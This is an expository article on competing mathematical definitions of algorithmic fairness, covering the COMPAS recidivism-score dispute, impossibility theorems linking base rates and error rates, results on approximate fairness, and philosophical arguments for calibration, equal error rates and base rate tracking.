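# Competing definitions of algorithmic fairness and their use in practice

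## The COMPAS dispute and the main definitions of fairness

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether algorithms used in decisions about people treat those people fairly. Most of these algorithms use records of past cases to estimate, for example, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, a borrower to repay or an applicant to do well in a job. A judge, lender or employer then takes the estimate into account. Computer scientists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed many formal fairness criteria, which are mathematical conditions that an algorithm's scores or decisions must meet to count as fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* cites a list of eleven, several of them closely related. The best-known criteria conflict with one another, and this conflict became public in 2016 in a dispute over a score that many American courts use.

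### From a score to a decision

A predictive model usually produces a score. To turn scores into decisions, someone sets a threshold, and the algorithm flags or selects everyone who scores above it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) writes the decision as 1 if R > t and 0 otherwise, where R is the score and t the threshold. A lower threshold includes more of the people who will go on to have the predicted outcome, but also more of those who will not.

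A decision based on a score usually matters more to the person than the score itself. Michigan planned to test a new system for predicting violence by prisoners, starting on 1 December 2026. A prisoner's security level there helps determine how freely he can move, how closely staff supervise him and which activities he can join, as Cartwright (2026) reported in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*.

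Once the outcome is known, each person falls into one of four cells:

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Does not have the outcome | True negative (TN) | False positive (FP) |
| Has the outcome | False negative (FN) | True positive (TP) |

"Positive" here means only that the algorithm flagged the person. Whether the flag harms them depends on how officials use it. A high risk score can lead to a longer sentence, but Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the US federal courts use one such score to direct efforts to reduce risk, so a high score may benefit the person.

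### What ProPublica and Northpointe each measured

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), labels scores of 1 to 4 Low, 5 to 7 Medium and 8 to 10 High. The tool does not use race as an input.

In *Machine Bias*, an investigation published by the news organisation ProPublica in May 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) concluded that COMPAS scores were biased against black defendants. They opened with two arrests in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old with a juvenile record of misdemeanours, had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter from the street. COMPAS gave her an 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools. COMPAS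 gave him a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

Two cases prove little, so the charge of bias rests on the statistics in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained the scores of people the county had assessed before trial in 2013 and 2014, matched them to criminal records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated both Medium and High scores as "higher risk". Of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 805, or 45%, as higher risk. Of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest, it had rated 349, or 23%, as higher risk. The opposite mistake was more common among white defendants. Of those who did have a new arrest, COMPAS had rated 48% as Low, compared with 28% of the black defendants who had one.

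Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion. The company looked at how many of the defendants COMPAS had rated higher risk were later arrested again. By ProPublica's own counts, this was 1,369 of 2,174 black defendants (63%) and 505 of 854 white defendants (59%). According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, Northpointe said it had designed the score to be correct about equally often for each group, and that a test with this property cannot be biased.

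Northpointe also objected that grouping Medium scores with High ones had inflated the false positives. This objection was weak. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reported that the racial gap grew when only High scores counted, with black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as white ones to be rated High. Chouldechova likewise found a marked imbalance at the higher threshold.

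Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who said they were not advocating for COMPAS, offered a more serious defence of it in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They compared the rates of new arrests among white and black defendants with the same label. Among people rated Low, 29% of white and 35% of black defendants had a new arrest; among those rated Medium, 53% and 56%; among those rated High, 73% and 75%. A High rating therefore corresponded to nearly the same rate in both groups, though the six-point gap at Low is not trivial. They also objected that ProPublica had studied people awaiting trial, whereas Northpointe had built these scales for people on probation or parole. That criticism of the study has some merit, but it applies equally to Broward County's use of the scores before trial.

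ProPublica's dataset contained a mistake that went unnoticed for three years while the dataset became a standard test bed for fairness research. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had kept people scored after 1 April 2014, for whom two years of records did not yet exist, only if they had reoffended. The dataset therefore included 998 too many reoffenders, which raised its overall two-year reoffending rate from about 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the figures that Northpointe relied on, because the share of flagged people with a new arrest rises with the number of reoffenders in the dataset. It does not affect the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people with no new arrest.

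Both sides also have the weakness of treating a new arrest as the sign of a new crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) again found higher scores and higher error rates for black people in the COMPAS data, and it quotes Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach on how using arrests this way fails to account for false arrests and for crimes that never lead to an arrest. Researchers mostly see only a recorded outcome, which is the result in the data that a model learns to predict. In all the definitions below, "the outcome" means this recorded outcome.

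By the end of 2016, four research teams had independently shown that no imperfect score could pass both sides' tests if Black and white defendants were rearrested at different rates. Broward County officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used COMPAS.

### The definitions

Most of the definitions compare fractions across groups. In the table, N is the number of people in a group. The percentages are calculated from ProPublica's counts, and a person counts as flagged if their score was Medium or High.

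| Quantity within one group | Formula | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who have the outcome | (TP + FN) / N | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: among people without the outcome, share flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: among people with the outcome, share not flagged | FN / (FN + TP) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: among people flagged, share who have the outcome | TP / (TP + FP) | 63% | 59% |
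| Selection rate: share flagged | (TP + FP) / N | 59% | 35% |

Much of the COMPAS dispute is about which number to divide the false positives by. The false positive rate divides them by everyone without the outcome, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly divides them by everyone the algorithm flagged. On the COMPAS counts, that error would change the rates from 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants to 37% and 41%, and the disparity ProPublica found would disappear.

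Predictive parity, the test Northpointe favoured, requires the positive predictive value to be the same in every group. Writing Y = 1 for having the outcome, and A and B for the groups:

P(Y = 1 | flagged, A) = P(Y = 1 | flagged, B)

COMPAS comes close, at 63% and 59%, and Chouldechova counts it as passing at this threshold and at higher ones.

Calibration within groups applies to the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. For every score s and every group g:

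P(Y = 1 | score = s, group = g) = s

If scores are calibrated, 70% of the people given a score of 0.7 have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not probabilities, so its defenders checked a looser version, in which a given score corresponds to the same rearrest rate in both groups. Calibrated scores can still fail predictive parity. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and most of the flagged people in one group score 0.9 while most of those in the other score 0.6. Even though the scores are calibrated, a flag is a much stronger sign of the outcome in the first group.

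Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced under that name, requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

P(flagged | Y = y, A) = P(flagged | Y = y, B), for y = 0 and for y = 1

ProPublica relied on measures of the kind used in equalised odds, and COMPAS fails this definition because both its false positive and false negative rates differ between Black and white defendants. Hardt and colleagues also offer a weaker version, equal opportunity, which applies only to people with the favourable outcome. In lending, it would require borrowers who would repay to have the same chance of a loan in every group, but would require nothing for those who would default.

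Demographic parity drops the outcome altogether and asks only for equal selection rates:

P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B)

Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could meet this condition by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. They add that even a perfect predictor would violate the condition where base rates differ. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. Individual fairness instead compares a person with similar people, and counterfactual fairness compares them with the same person had their race or sex been different.

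### Two groups of 1,000

The conflict is easier to follow in a hypothetical case where an algorithm sorts two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 500 people have the outcome, and in group B, 300 do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome, flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Have the outcome, missed | 150 | 90 |
| Do not have the outcome, wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Do not have the outcome, not flagged | 350 | 610 |
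| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 70% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |

Predictive parity holds exactly, because 70% of the people flagged in each group have the outcome. The algorithm also misses the same share of people with the outcome in both groups. But equalized odds fails, because a person without the outcome is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A (150 of 500) as in group B (90 of 700). Demographic parity also fails, because the algorithm flags 50% of group A and 30% of group B.

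Predictive parity also puts no condition on the people the algorithm does not flag. Flagged people here are equally likely to have the outcome in both groups, but among those not flagged, 30% in group A have it, compared with 12.9% in group B.

### The earlier dispute over tests

Researchers on educational and employment tests had much the same argument between 1966 and 1976 as the one over COMPAS in 2016, as Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) recount in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 had outlawed discrimination in employment and in federally funded programmes, and people began to ask whether standard tests broke the new law.

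Anne Cleary, who worked for the company behind the SAT, an American college entrance test, called a test biased if a single prediction line for all students consistently predicted too high or too low a result for one group. Her rule is close to calibration. When she compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions, she found little bias of this kind. Critics, including Robert Thorndike, replied that her rule ignored the different error rates that arise when base rates differ. Thorndike wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in each group. (The two groups above pass his test, because group A has 500 people selected and 500 who would succeed, and group B has 300 of each.) In 1971 Richard Darlington proved that Cleary's rule and Thorndike's cannot both hold except in special cases.

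Other modern criteria followed within five years. Nancy Cole proposed what is now called equal opportunity in 1973, Robert Linn described predictive parity the same year without endorsing it, and Petersen and Novick considered equalized odds in 1976. The professional standards that Flores and colleagues accused ProPublica of ignoring come from the same field of testing.

Then the work on quantitative definitions largely stopped. Petersen and Novick had concluded that parity between groups was not viable in practice, and Linn had warned that each model reflected values that its users needed to discuss openly. In 2001, Cole called the results "ultimately disappointing" because nobody had found a generally accepted way to tell whether a test was fair. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) describes the debate as still unresolved after sixty years.

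Which of these definitions is right, for courts or for anyone else, therefore remains an open question. Cole's disappointment also raises the question of whether such definitions are any use in practice to the people who build the models or to the caseworkers, lenders and clinicians who have to act on the scores.

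## Why the main definitions cannot all be satisfied

The definitions conflict for arithmetical reasons whenever two groups have different base rates and the predictions about them are imperfect. This is true whether the predictions come from an algorithm or from a judge sorting defendants by hand.

### The equation behind the COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova found a single equation that links the base rate (p), the positive predictive value (PPV), the false negative rate (FNR) and the false positive rate (FPR) within any group. It takes three steps to derive for a group of N people:

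1. The number of people with the outcome is pN. The algorithm flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so the true positives number TP = (1 − FNR) × pN.
2. Of the people flagged, a share PPV has the outcome. For each true positive there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, and FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The false positive rate divides FP by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome.

Putting these together gives:

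FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The term p/(1 − p) is the odds of the outcome, or the number of people with it for each person without it. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only the odds can differ on the right side of the equation, so the groups' false positive rates must differ in the same proportion as their odds.

The equation gives the same false positive rates as the earlier table for the two hypothetical groups of 1,000, which both had a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30%. For group A, with a base rate of 50%, the rate is 0.5/0.5 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 30%. For group B, with a base rate of 30%, it is 0.3/0.7 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 12.9%.

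Chouldechova described the racial gap in COMPAS's errors as a direct consequence of predictive parity and unequal base rates, which is mostly right. On ProPublica's counts, the odds of a new arrest were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. If a tool had equal positive predictive values and equal false negative rates for both groups, its false positive rate would also have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was about 1.9. COMPAS also missed a much smaller share of rearrested Black defendants than of rearrested white defendants, which widened the gap.

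A designer could make the hypothetical algorithm satisfy equalized odds by cutting group A's false positive rate to group B's 12.9% while keeping A's 350 correct flags. A's false positives then fall from 150 to 64. Of the 414 people now flagged in A, 350 (84%) have the outcome, compared with 70% of those flagged in B. Because a flag is now stronger evidence of the outcome in A than in B, an official who knows this has a reason to treat flagged people in the two groups differently.

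The repair also requires the designer to know which 86 false alarms to drop, which takes better information about group A. Without that information, the designer could instead equalise the rates by wrongly flagging another 120 people in group B. This would lower B's PPV to 50% and leave nobody in group A better off.

Matsui Smola and Smola show that, even when base rates differ, a decision rule can have equal error rates and equal PPVs across groups if it produces no false positives or no true positives. A rule with no false positives doesn't have to predict perfectly. It can miss half the people with the outcome in each group and still meet both conditions.

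### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's equation applies to yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
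- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions extend equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates to scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof is short. A calibrated score matches the share of people with the outcome at every level, so its average over a whole group must equal the group's base rate. Now suppose both balance conditions hold, and write m1 for the average score of people with the outcome and m0 for the average score of people without it. Each group's average is a mixture of the two:

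p_A = p_A × m1 + (1 − p_A) × m0

p_B = p_B × m1 + (1 − p_B) × m0

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B) × (m1 − m0)

If the base rates differ, dividing both sides by p_A − p_B gives m1 − m0 = 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, m1 must be 1 and m0 must be 0. Everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone without it scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

A calibrated score can still meet one of the balance conditions. If people with the outcome have an average score of 0.7 in both hypothetical groups, calibration requires an average of 0.30 in group A and 0.129 in group B for people without it. *On Fairness and Calibration*, by Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, showed that calibration is in general compatible with only a single error constraint, such as equal false negative rates.

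A score can meet all three conditions when base rates are equal, but it may not be useful. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which everyone gets the same score, equal to the shared base rate. They did not recommend which condition to give up when base rates differ.

### Why demographic parity conflicts with the rest

Demographic parity, applied to scores, requires each group to have the same distribution of scores. This conflicts with calibration, because calibrated scores average 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

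The conflict with equalized odds depends on how informative the algorithm is. Writing TPR for the true positive rate, which is 1 − FNR, the share of a group that an algorithm flags is:

selection rate = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

If both groups have the same error rates, their selection rates differ by the base-rate gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. The repaired algorithm, for instance, flags 41% of group A and 30% of group B. When base rates differ, the selection rates can be equal only if the algorithm flags people with and without the outcome equally often, and then its flags carry no information about the outcome.

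Predictive parity, unlike calibration, can coexist with demographic parity. Suppose the algorithm flags 300 of the 1,000 people in each group and is right about 210 of them. Both groups then have a selection rate of 30% and a PPV of 70%. But the algorithm misses 290 of the 500 people with the outcome in group A (58%) and only 90 of the 300 in group B (30%). The definitions conflict again if unflagged people must also be equally likely to have the outcome in both groups. In this example, 41% of unflagged people have it in group A and 13% in group B.

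### The Pokémon theorem

Each of these results rules out a particular combination of criteria. Matsui Smola and Smola's main result is that no finite list of criteria, however long or well chosen, can certify an algorithm as fair.

A fairness criterion can be defined broadly as any function of people's data whose average should be the same in both groups. For demographic parity, the function equals 1 for a flagged person and 0 for anyone else. Each group can then be represented as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, built so that groups with different data always have different arrows. Subtracting one arrow from the other gives a third, which represents the difference between the groups. Each criterion is a direction in this space and measures how far the difference extends in that direction. The criterion is met when the difference is at right angles to that direction.

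Suppose each fairness criterion checks for a difference between groups along one direction. In an ordinary room, if one criterion checks north to south and another checks east to west, groups that differ only vertically meet both. A third, vertical criterion would detect that difference, and these three are enough to detect any difference in the room. In a space with infinitely many dimensions, however, every finite list of criteria misses some differences. If the groups differ but meet every criterion on the list, they fail a further criterion that checks along the direction of their difference. Unlike the earlier theorems, this holds even when base rates are equal.

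A short list of well-chosen criteria can still detect most of the difference. Matsui Smola and Smola calculated how many of the mathematically best criteria were needed to detect 90% of the squared difference. They needed two for the COMPAS data on Black and white defendants, 12 for a dataset on the incomes of men and women, and 30 for Californian census data on white and non-white residents.

The theorem is about fairness only if every statistical difference between groups is grounds for a moral complaint, and it is hard to see why it would be. In the data on men and women, the criterion that best detects the difference tracks hours worked most closely. A difference in working hours may result from an injustice, but it exists before anyone builds an algorithm, and it gives nobody a complaint against a lender until the lender uses it to treat someone worse. Matsui Smola and Smola conclude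 that unfairness originates in the data, but this follows only because they equate unfairness with difference. They accept that whether a difference matters for a decision "depends on the application".

The theorem also matters less when an auditor examines only an algorithm's output. COMPAS scores take ten values, so nine comparisons, one at each possible threshold, are enough to establish that two groups have the same distribution of scores. For a yes-or-no flag, an auditor can check demographic parity with one comparison and equalized odds with two. No finite list of comparisons can establish that two groups are alike in every respect, but few auditors need to know that. Matsui Smola and Smola advise choosing criteria for the people affected. They suggest that criminal courts might prioritize equal error rates, while an employer might prioritize equal selection rates.

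### When small gaps are acceptable

The proofs so far cover only exact equality, which hardly anyone needs in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can approximately meet their three conditions only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. This result rules out less as people tolerate larger gaps.

Matsui Smola and Smola show that if scores are calibrated, the two groups' average scores must differ by at least the base-rate gap times the score's average error, either among people with the outcome or among those without it. If base rates differ by 20 points and the score is off by 0.4 on average, the difference is at least 8 points. With the same average error and a base-rate gap of 5 points, it can be as small as 2 points.

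For flags, Chouldechova's equation gives the limits directly. Each entry in the table is the largest share of the people in group B who have the outcome that the algorithm can flag if the FPR, FNR and PPV each differ between the groups by no more than the tolerance at the top. The table assumes that group A's base rate is 50% and that 70% of the people flagged in group B have the outcome.

| Base rate in group B | 2-point tolerance | 5-point tolerance | 10-point tolerance |
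|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 73% | No limit | No limit |
| 40% | 27% | No limit | No limit |
| 35% | 18% | 65% | No limit |
| 30% | 14% | 45% | No limit |

With a tolerance of 5 points, the conflict disappears for a base-rate gap of 10 points, because small differences in all three measures can together account for the gap. The conflict starts to matter at a gap of about 12 points, and at 20 points the algorithm must miss more than half the people it is meant to find. With a tolerance of 2 points, even a 10-point gap substantially limits the algorithm. Better predictions help a great deal. If the PPV in group B were 90%, the 5-point column would have no limits. The 10-point column is less reassuring than it looks, because that tolerance would allow false positive rates of 20% in one group and 30% in the other.

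Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, made the fullest case that the conflict is mild in practice. Their theorem concerns algorithms whose FPR, FNR and accuracy (the share of all people classified correctly) each differ between groups by no more than a tolerance γ. If the base-rate gap is d, the share of all possible pairs of FPR and FNR that can meet this condition is:

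4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

For a 20-point gap, this is 36% with a tolerance of 2 points and 75% with a tolerance of 5. It reaches 100% when the tolerance is half the gap. However, the theorem replaces positive predictive value (PPV) with accuracy, which is much easier to equalise. An algorithm that is wrong about 30% of the people with the outcome and 30% of those without it is 70% accurate in every group, whatever the base rates, so accuracy and error rates can both be exactly equal across groups.

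For PPV, Bell and colleagues found no such formula, so they had a computer count the combinations of rates that satisfied the conditions. There were 3,640 with no tolerance, all at equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations still worked when base rates differed by up to about 20 points, particularly when base rates were near 50%. The count does not measure how useful each combination is, and some combinations miss most of the people with the outcome.

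They then looked for selections that met all the conditions in five real datasets, covering school results in Ukraine and Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh and American census data. They found at least one for 29 of the 32 pairings of an outcome with a characteristic such as sex or race. For late loan payments by sex, with base rates of 21% and 24%, selections of every size were possible. For diabetes by sex, with base rates of 90% and 45%, only selections of 5% to 10% of the patients were. This fits their finding that the conditions conflict less when a programme has few places.

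One failure occurred on a Ukrainian-language exam where the base rates were 4.3% for girls and 10.7% for boys, a gap of only 6.4 points. When rates are this low, gaps in points can mislead. An algorithm that flagged everyone with the outcome and had a PPV of 70% for both sexes would have false positive rates of 1.9% for girls and 5.1% for boys. Those rates are only about 3 points apart, but boys without the outcome would be 2.7 times as likely as girls without it to be wrongly flagged. Anyone who sets a tolerance has to decide whether to measure it in points or as a ratio.

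The experiment used known outcomes to show that suitable sets of people existed. Bell and colleagues did not train a model that could find those people in advance, and they left that problem open. They also noted that dividing people more finely, for example by race and sex together, usually widens the largest base-rate gap. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) nonetheless endorses the view that impossibility results often overstate the trade-offs in practice. That view is correct when base-rate gaps are moderate and tolerances are generous, but it does not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, whose theorem already allows for nearly equal base rates.

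*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that works on new cases. It sorts an existing model's scores into bins, then randomly moves some people into nearby bins, with probabilities that differ by group. An optimiser chooses these probabilities to change scores as little as possible while keeping demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity within set tolerances.

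In one test, the largest violation of demographic parity in any bin fell from 0.021 to 0.011, and the largest violation of equalized odds fell from 0.033 to 0.014. The model still ranked people with the outcome above people without it almost as well as before. But the largest violation of predictive parity rose from 0.147 to 0.155, so the groups' outcome rates still differed by about 15 percentage points in at least one bin. In a second test, the largest violation of predictive parity fell only from 0.109 to 0.099. The low figures for demographic parity and equalized odds also make the method look somewhat better than it is, because differences within single bins can add up across all the bins above a threshold.

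These results treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who change their behaviour in response to the algorithm, and proves that equal error rates and predictive parity can then both hold. By Chouldechova's equation, an algorithm that makes some false positives can satisfy both only if the groups' base rates become equal. The result therefore matters where a decision rule can change how often people reoffend or default, by different amounts in different groups.

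### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

Another way to ease the conflict is to apply some criteria to the scores and others to the decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues placed all their conditions on the score, and Chouldechova placed all hers on the flag. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) require calibrated scores but equal error rates only for the resulting decisions, with one threshold for everyone.

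For example, the repaired algorithm could give flagged people in group A a score of 0.84 and the rest of the group 0.26. In group B, the scores would be 0.70 and 0.13. These scores are calibrated because each equals the share of people receiving it who have the outcome. A threshold of 0.5 flags the same people as before, with an FNR of 30% and an FPR of 12.9% in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem still holds, because the average score of people with the outcome differs between the groups, at 0.67 in group A and 0.53 in group B.

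The approach works only if, in each group, the share of people with the outcome is at or above the threshold among those flagged and below it among the rest. With a threshold of 0.5 and a base rate of 30% in group B, the true positive rate must be at least 2.3 times the false positive rate. With a base rate of 10%, it must be at least nine times the false positive rate. The approach therefore requires accurate predictions when base rates differ widely. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar conclude that removing informative data can make fairness harder to achieve.

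They applied the method to COMPAS scores from Broward County and eliminated the racial gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. They also simulated a lender, using survey data on whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities. The most accurate model approved 79.5% of creditworthy people with higher education and 66.1% of those without it. Their method, which here equalised only these approval rates, brought both to 72.7% and raised the lender's losses by about 3%. Leaving out sensitive information such as demographic data did worse than their method on every count. It approved 60.3% of creditworthy people with higher education and 51.8% of those without it, and raised losses by about 14%.

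This method still fails predictive parity, the test Northpointe relied on. As in the repaired example, people flagged in one group are more likely to have the outcome than people flagged in the other. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) instead uses calibrated scores to make decisions that equalise the share of people with the outcome across groups, both among those flagged (predictive parity) and among those not flagged. If the scores are miscalibrated by at most 3 points, neither share differs between groups by more than 6 points. When base rates differ, the error rates of these decisions generally have to differ as well, so users of either method still have to choose between predictive parity and equal error rates.

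## Should a score mean the same thing for every group, or err equally often?

Designers who cannot have both predictive parity and equal error rates need a reason to prefer one. The principle that like cases deserve like treatment doesn't settle the choice because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it fits both. Defenders of calibration count two defendants as alike if the evidence about them points to the same risk. Defenders of equal error rates count them as alike if both reoffend or neither does. Philosophers have tried to work out which likeness matters for fairness.

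### Coins and rooms

The main argument for calibration works by elimination. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, reasons that if a criterion is necessary for fairness, no perfectly fair algorithm can violate it. A single perfectly fair algorithm that does violate it is enough to refute the criterion. Real algorithms are too controversial to serve as the example, so Hedden invents one:

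1. Everyone in a population receives a coin at random. The coins have different chances of landing heads, and each carries a label giving its true chance.
2. Someone sends each person at random to room A or room B.
3. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It reads the label and gives that number as the person's score. If the number is above 0.5 it predicts heads, and if below, tails.

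Hedden considers this algorithm perfectly fair. It uses the one relevant fact about each person and ignores which room they are in. No predictor could do better, but it still makes mistakes, because a coin labelled 0.75 lands tails a quarter of the time and nobody can know in advance when.

Suppose room A holds 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125, while room B holds ten with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, ten of the 20 people in each room are "heads people", meaning their coins land heads. The table applies the eleven criteria Hedden lists, each of which requires some quantity to be equal in both rooms.

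| Quantity | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of heads people at each score (calibration within groups) | Equals the score | Equals the score |
| Average score of heads people | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of tails people | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Among people predicted tails, share who are tails people | 87.5% | 60% |
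| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Selection rate (share predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| Number predicted heads divided by number of heads people | 1.2 | 1.0 |

In the theorems about COMPAS, the criteria conflict because base rates differ between groups. Here the base rates are equal, but ten of the eleven criteria still fail, and only calibration holds.

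They fail because room A contains mostly clear cases and room B contains close calls, where any predictor makes more mistakes. An error rate averages over a whole group, including people whose scores are far from the threshold, so it changes with the mix of people even when the algorithm applies the same rule to everyone. Hedden calls this problem infra-marginality, a term from earlier work on police searches. That work rests on the view that fairness concerns the people at the margin, so the least risky person flagged in one group should be exactly as risky as the least risky person flagged in the other.

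Calibration holds in Hedden's coin example, but that does not prove it is necessary for fairness, so Hedden argues for it separately. If a score of 0.7 went with a 70% risk in one group and a 50% risk in another, anyone reading the score would need to know the person's group to judge their risk. Hedden thinks this looks like treating people differently because of their group. He cautiously concludes that no criterion on the list is necessary for fairness, "except perhaps" calibration.

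Hedden also doubts that calibration is enough. Fairness might require an algorithm to ignore group membership too, and sometimes an algorithm can't do that and stay calibrated. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and each coin in room B has a 30% chance. The algorithm can then give calibrated scores only by using the room. In such a case, Hedden would give up the rule against using group membership before he gave up calibration.

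### Who can complain about a false positive rate

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, attacks equal false positive rates more directly, with an example about grades in two sections of a course. The false positive rate is 10% in one section and 40% in the other. A single standard can produce rates like these. Suppose an instructor gives each student a calibrated score of 0.8 or 0.2 for the chance of failing, and flags everyone who scores 0.8:

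| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Students scoring 0.8 (flagged) | 40 | 80 |
| Students scoring 0.2 (not flagged) | 90 | 30 |
| Flagged students who pass | 8 | 16 |
| Unflagged students who pass | 72 | 24 |
| False positive rate | 8/80 = 10% | 16/40 = 40% |

A student in section 2 whom the instructor wrongly flags can complain about the mistake, but not that being in section 2 exposed her to it. Her score would have been the same in section 1, so she has no reason to prefer either section.

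Long argues that miscalibration is different because it amounts to using a different threshold for each group. If scores overstate the risk in section 2 by ten points, a threshold of 0.5 for everyone flags section 2 students whose real risk is only 0.4. A section 2 student with a real risk of 0.45 would not have been flagged in section 1, so she does have a complaint about her section. Long accepts that unequal false positive rates can matter indirectly, but not that they are themselves a measure of unfairness.

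The argument depends on the student keeping her score when she changes sections, but a defendant's score might not stay the same if his race were different. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, a Black defendant might have had fewer prior arrests, and so a lower score, had he been white. He may then have a reason to prefer being in the other group, even though the algorithm applies the same standard to both.

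Equalized odds is appealing partly because a perfect predictor always satisfies it, even when base rates differ. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, argue that this advantage is an artefact of yes-or-no outcomes and has less force for other kinds of prediction. They call the criterion "ultimately misleading". The coins show a related problem, since no predictor can be perfect when the outcome depends partly on chance. Error rates then group people by outcomes that nobody could have known when the decision was made.

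### Base rate tracking

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, defends an alternative to calibration that he first proposed in 2022. Base rate tracking requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates:

average score of A − average score of B = p_A − p_B

Under Eva's criterion, the gap between two groups' average scores must match the gap between their base rates. If the base rates are 50% and 30%, for example, the average scores must differ by 20 points. The idea is that an algorithm should treat two groups differently only to the extent that they behave differently. Eva thinks it is just as compelling that groups that behave differently should get correspondingly different scores. If women reoffend much less often than men, a tool that predicts similar rates for both is unfair to women. He leaves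 open whether to measure the gaps as differences, as in the 20-point example, or as ratios.

The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether fairness requires treating people differently when they pose different risks. Airports screen everyone's bags even though some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden, and many people consider this the fair policy.

Base rate tracking also passes Hedden's test, because the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that every calibrated score satisfies base rate tracking, which is the weaker condition. The coin example therefore gives no reason to prefer calibration to base rate tracking.

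*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) recounts a case about car drivers that Eva uses to reject calibration. An algorithm uses credit scores to assign risk scores to young and old drivers. Among drivers with a risk score of 5%, the true risk is 3.75% for the young and 2.5% for the old, so the algorithm is too harsh on those old drivers relative to the young. Among drivers with a risk score of 10%, the mistake favours the old, and the two mistakes cancel out. Eva concludes that the algorithm favours neither age group, although it is not calibrated. Hu replies that this is little consolation to an old driver with good credit, whose harsh treatment is offset by leniency towards old drivers with bad credit.

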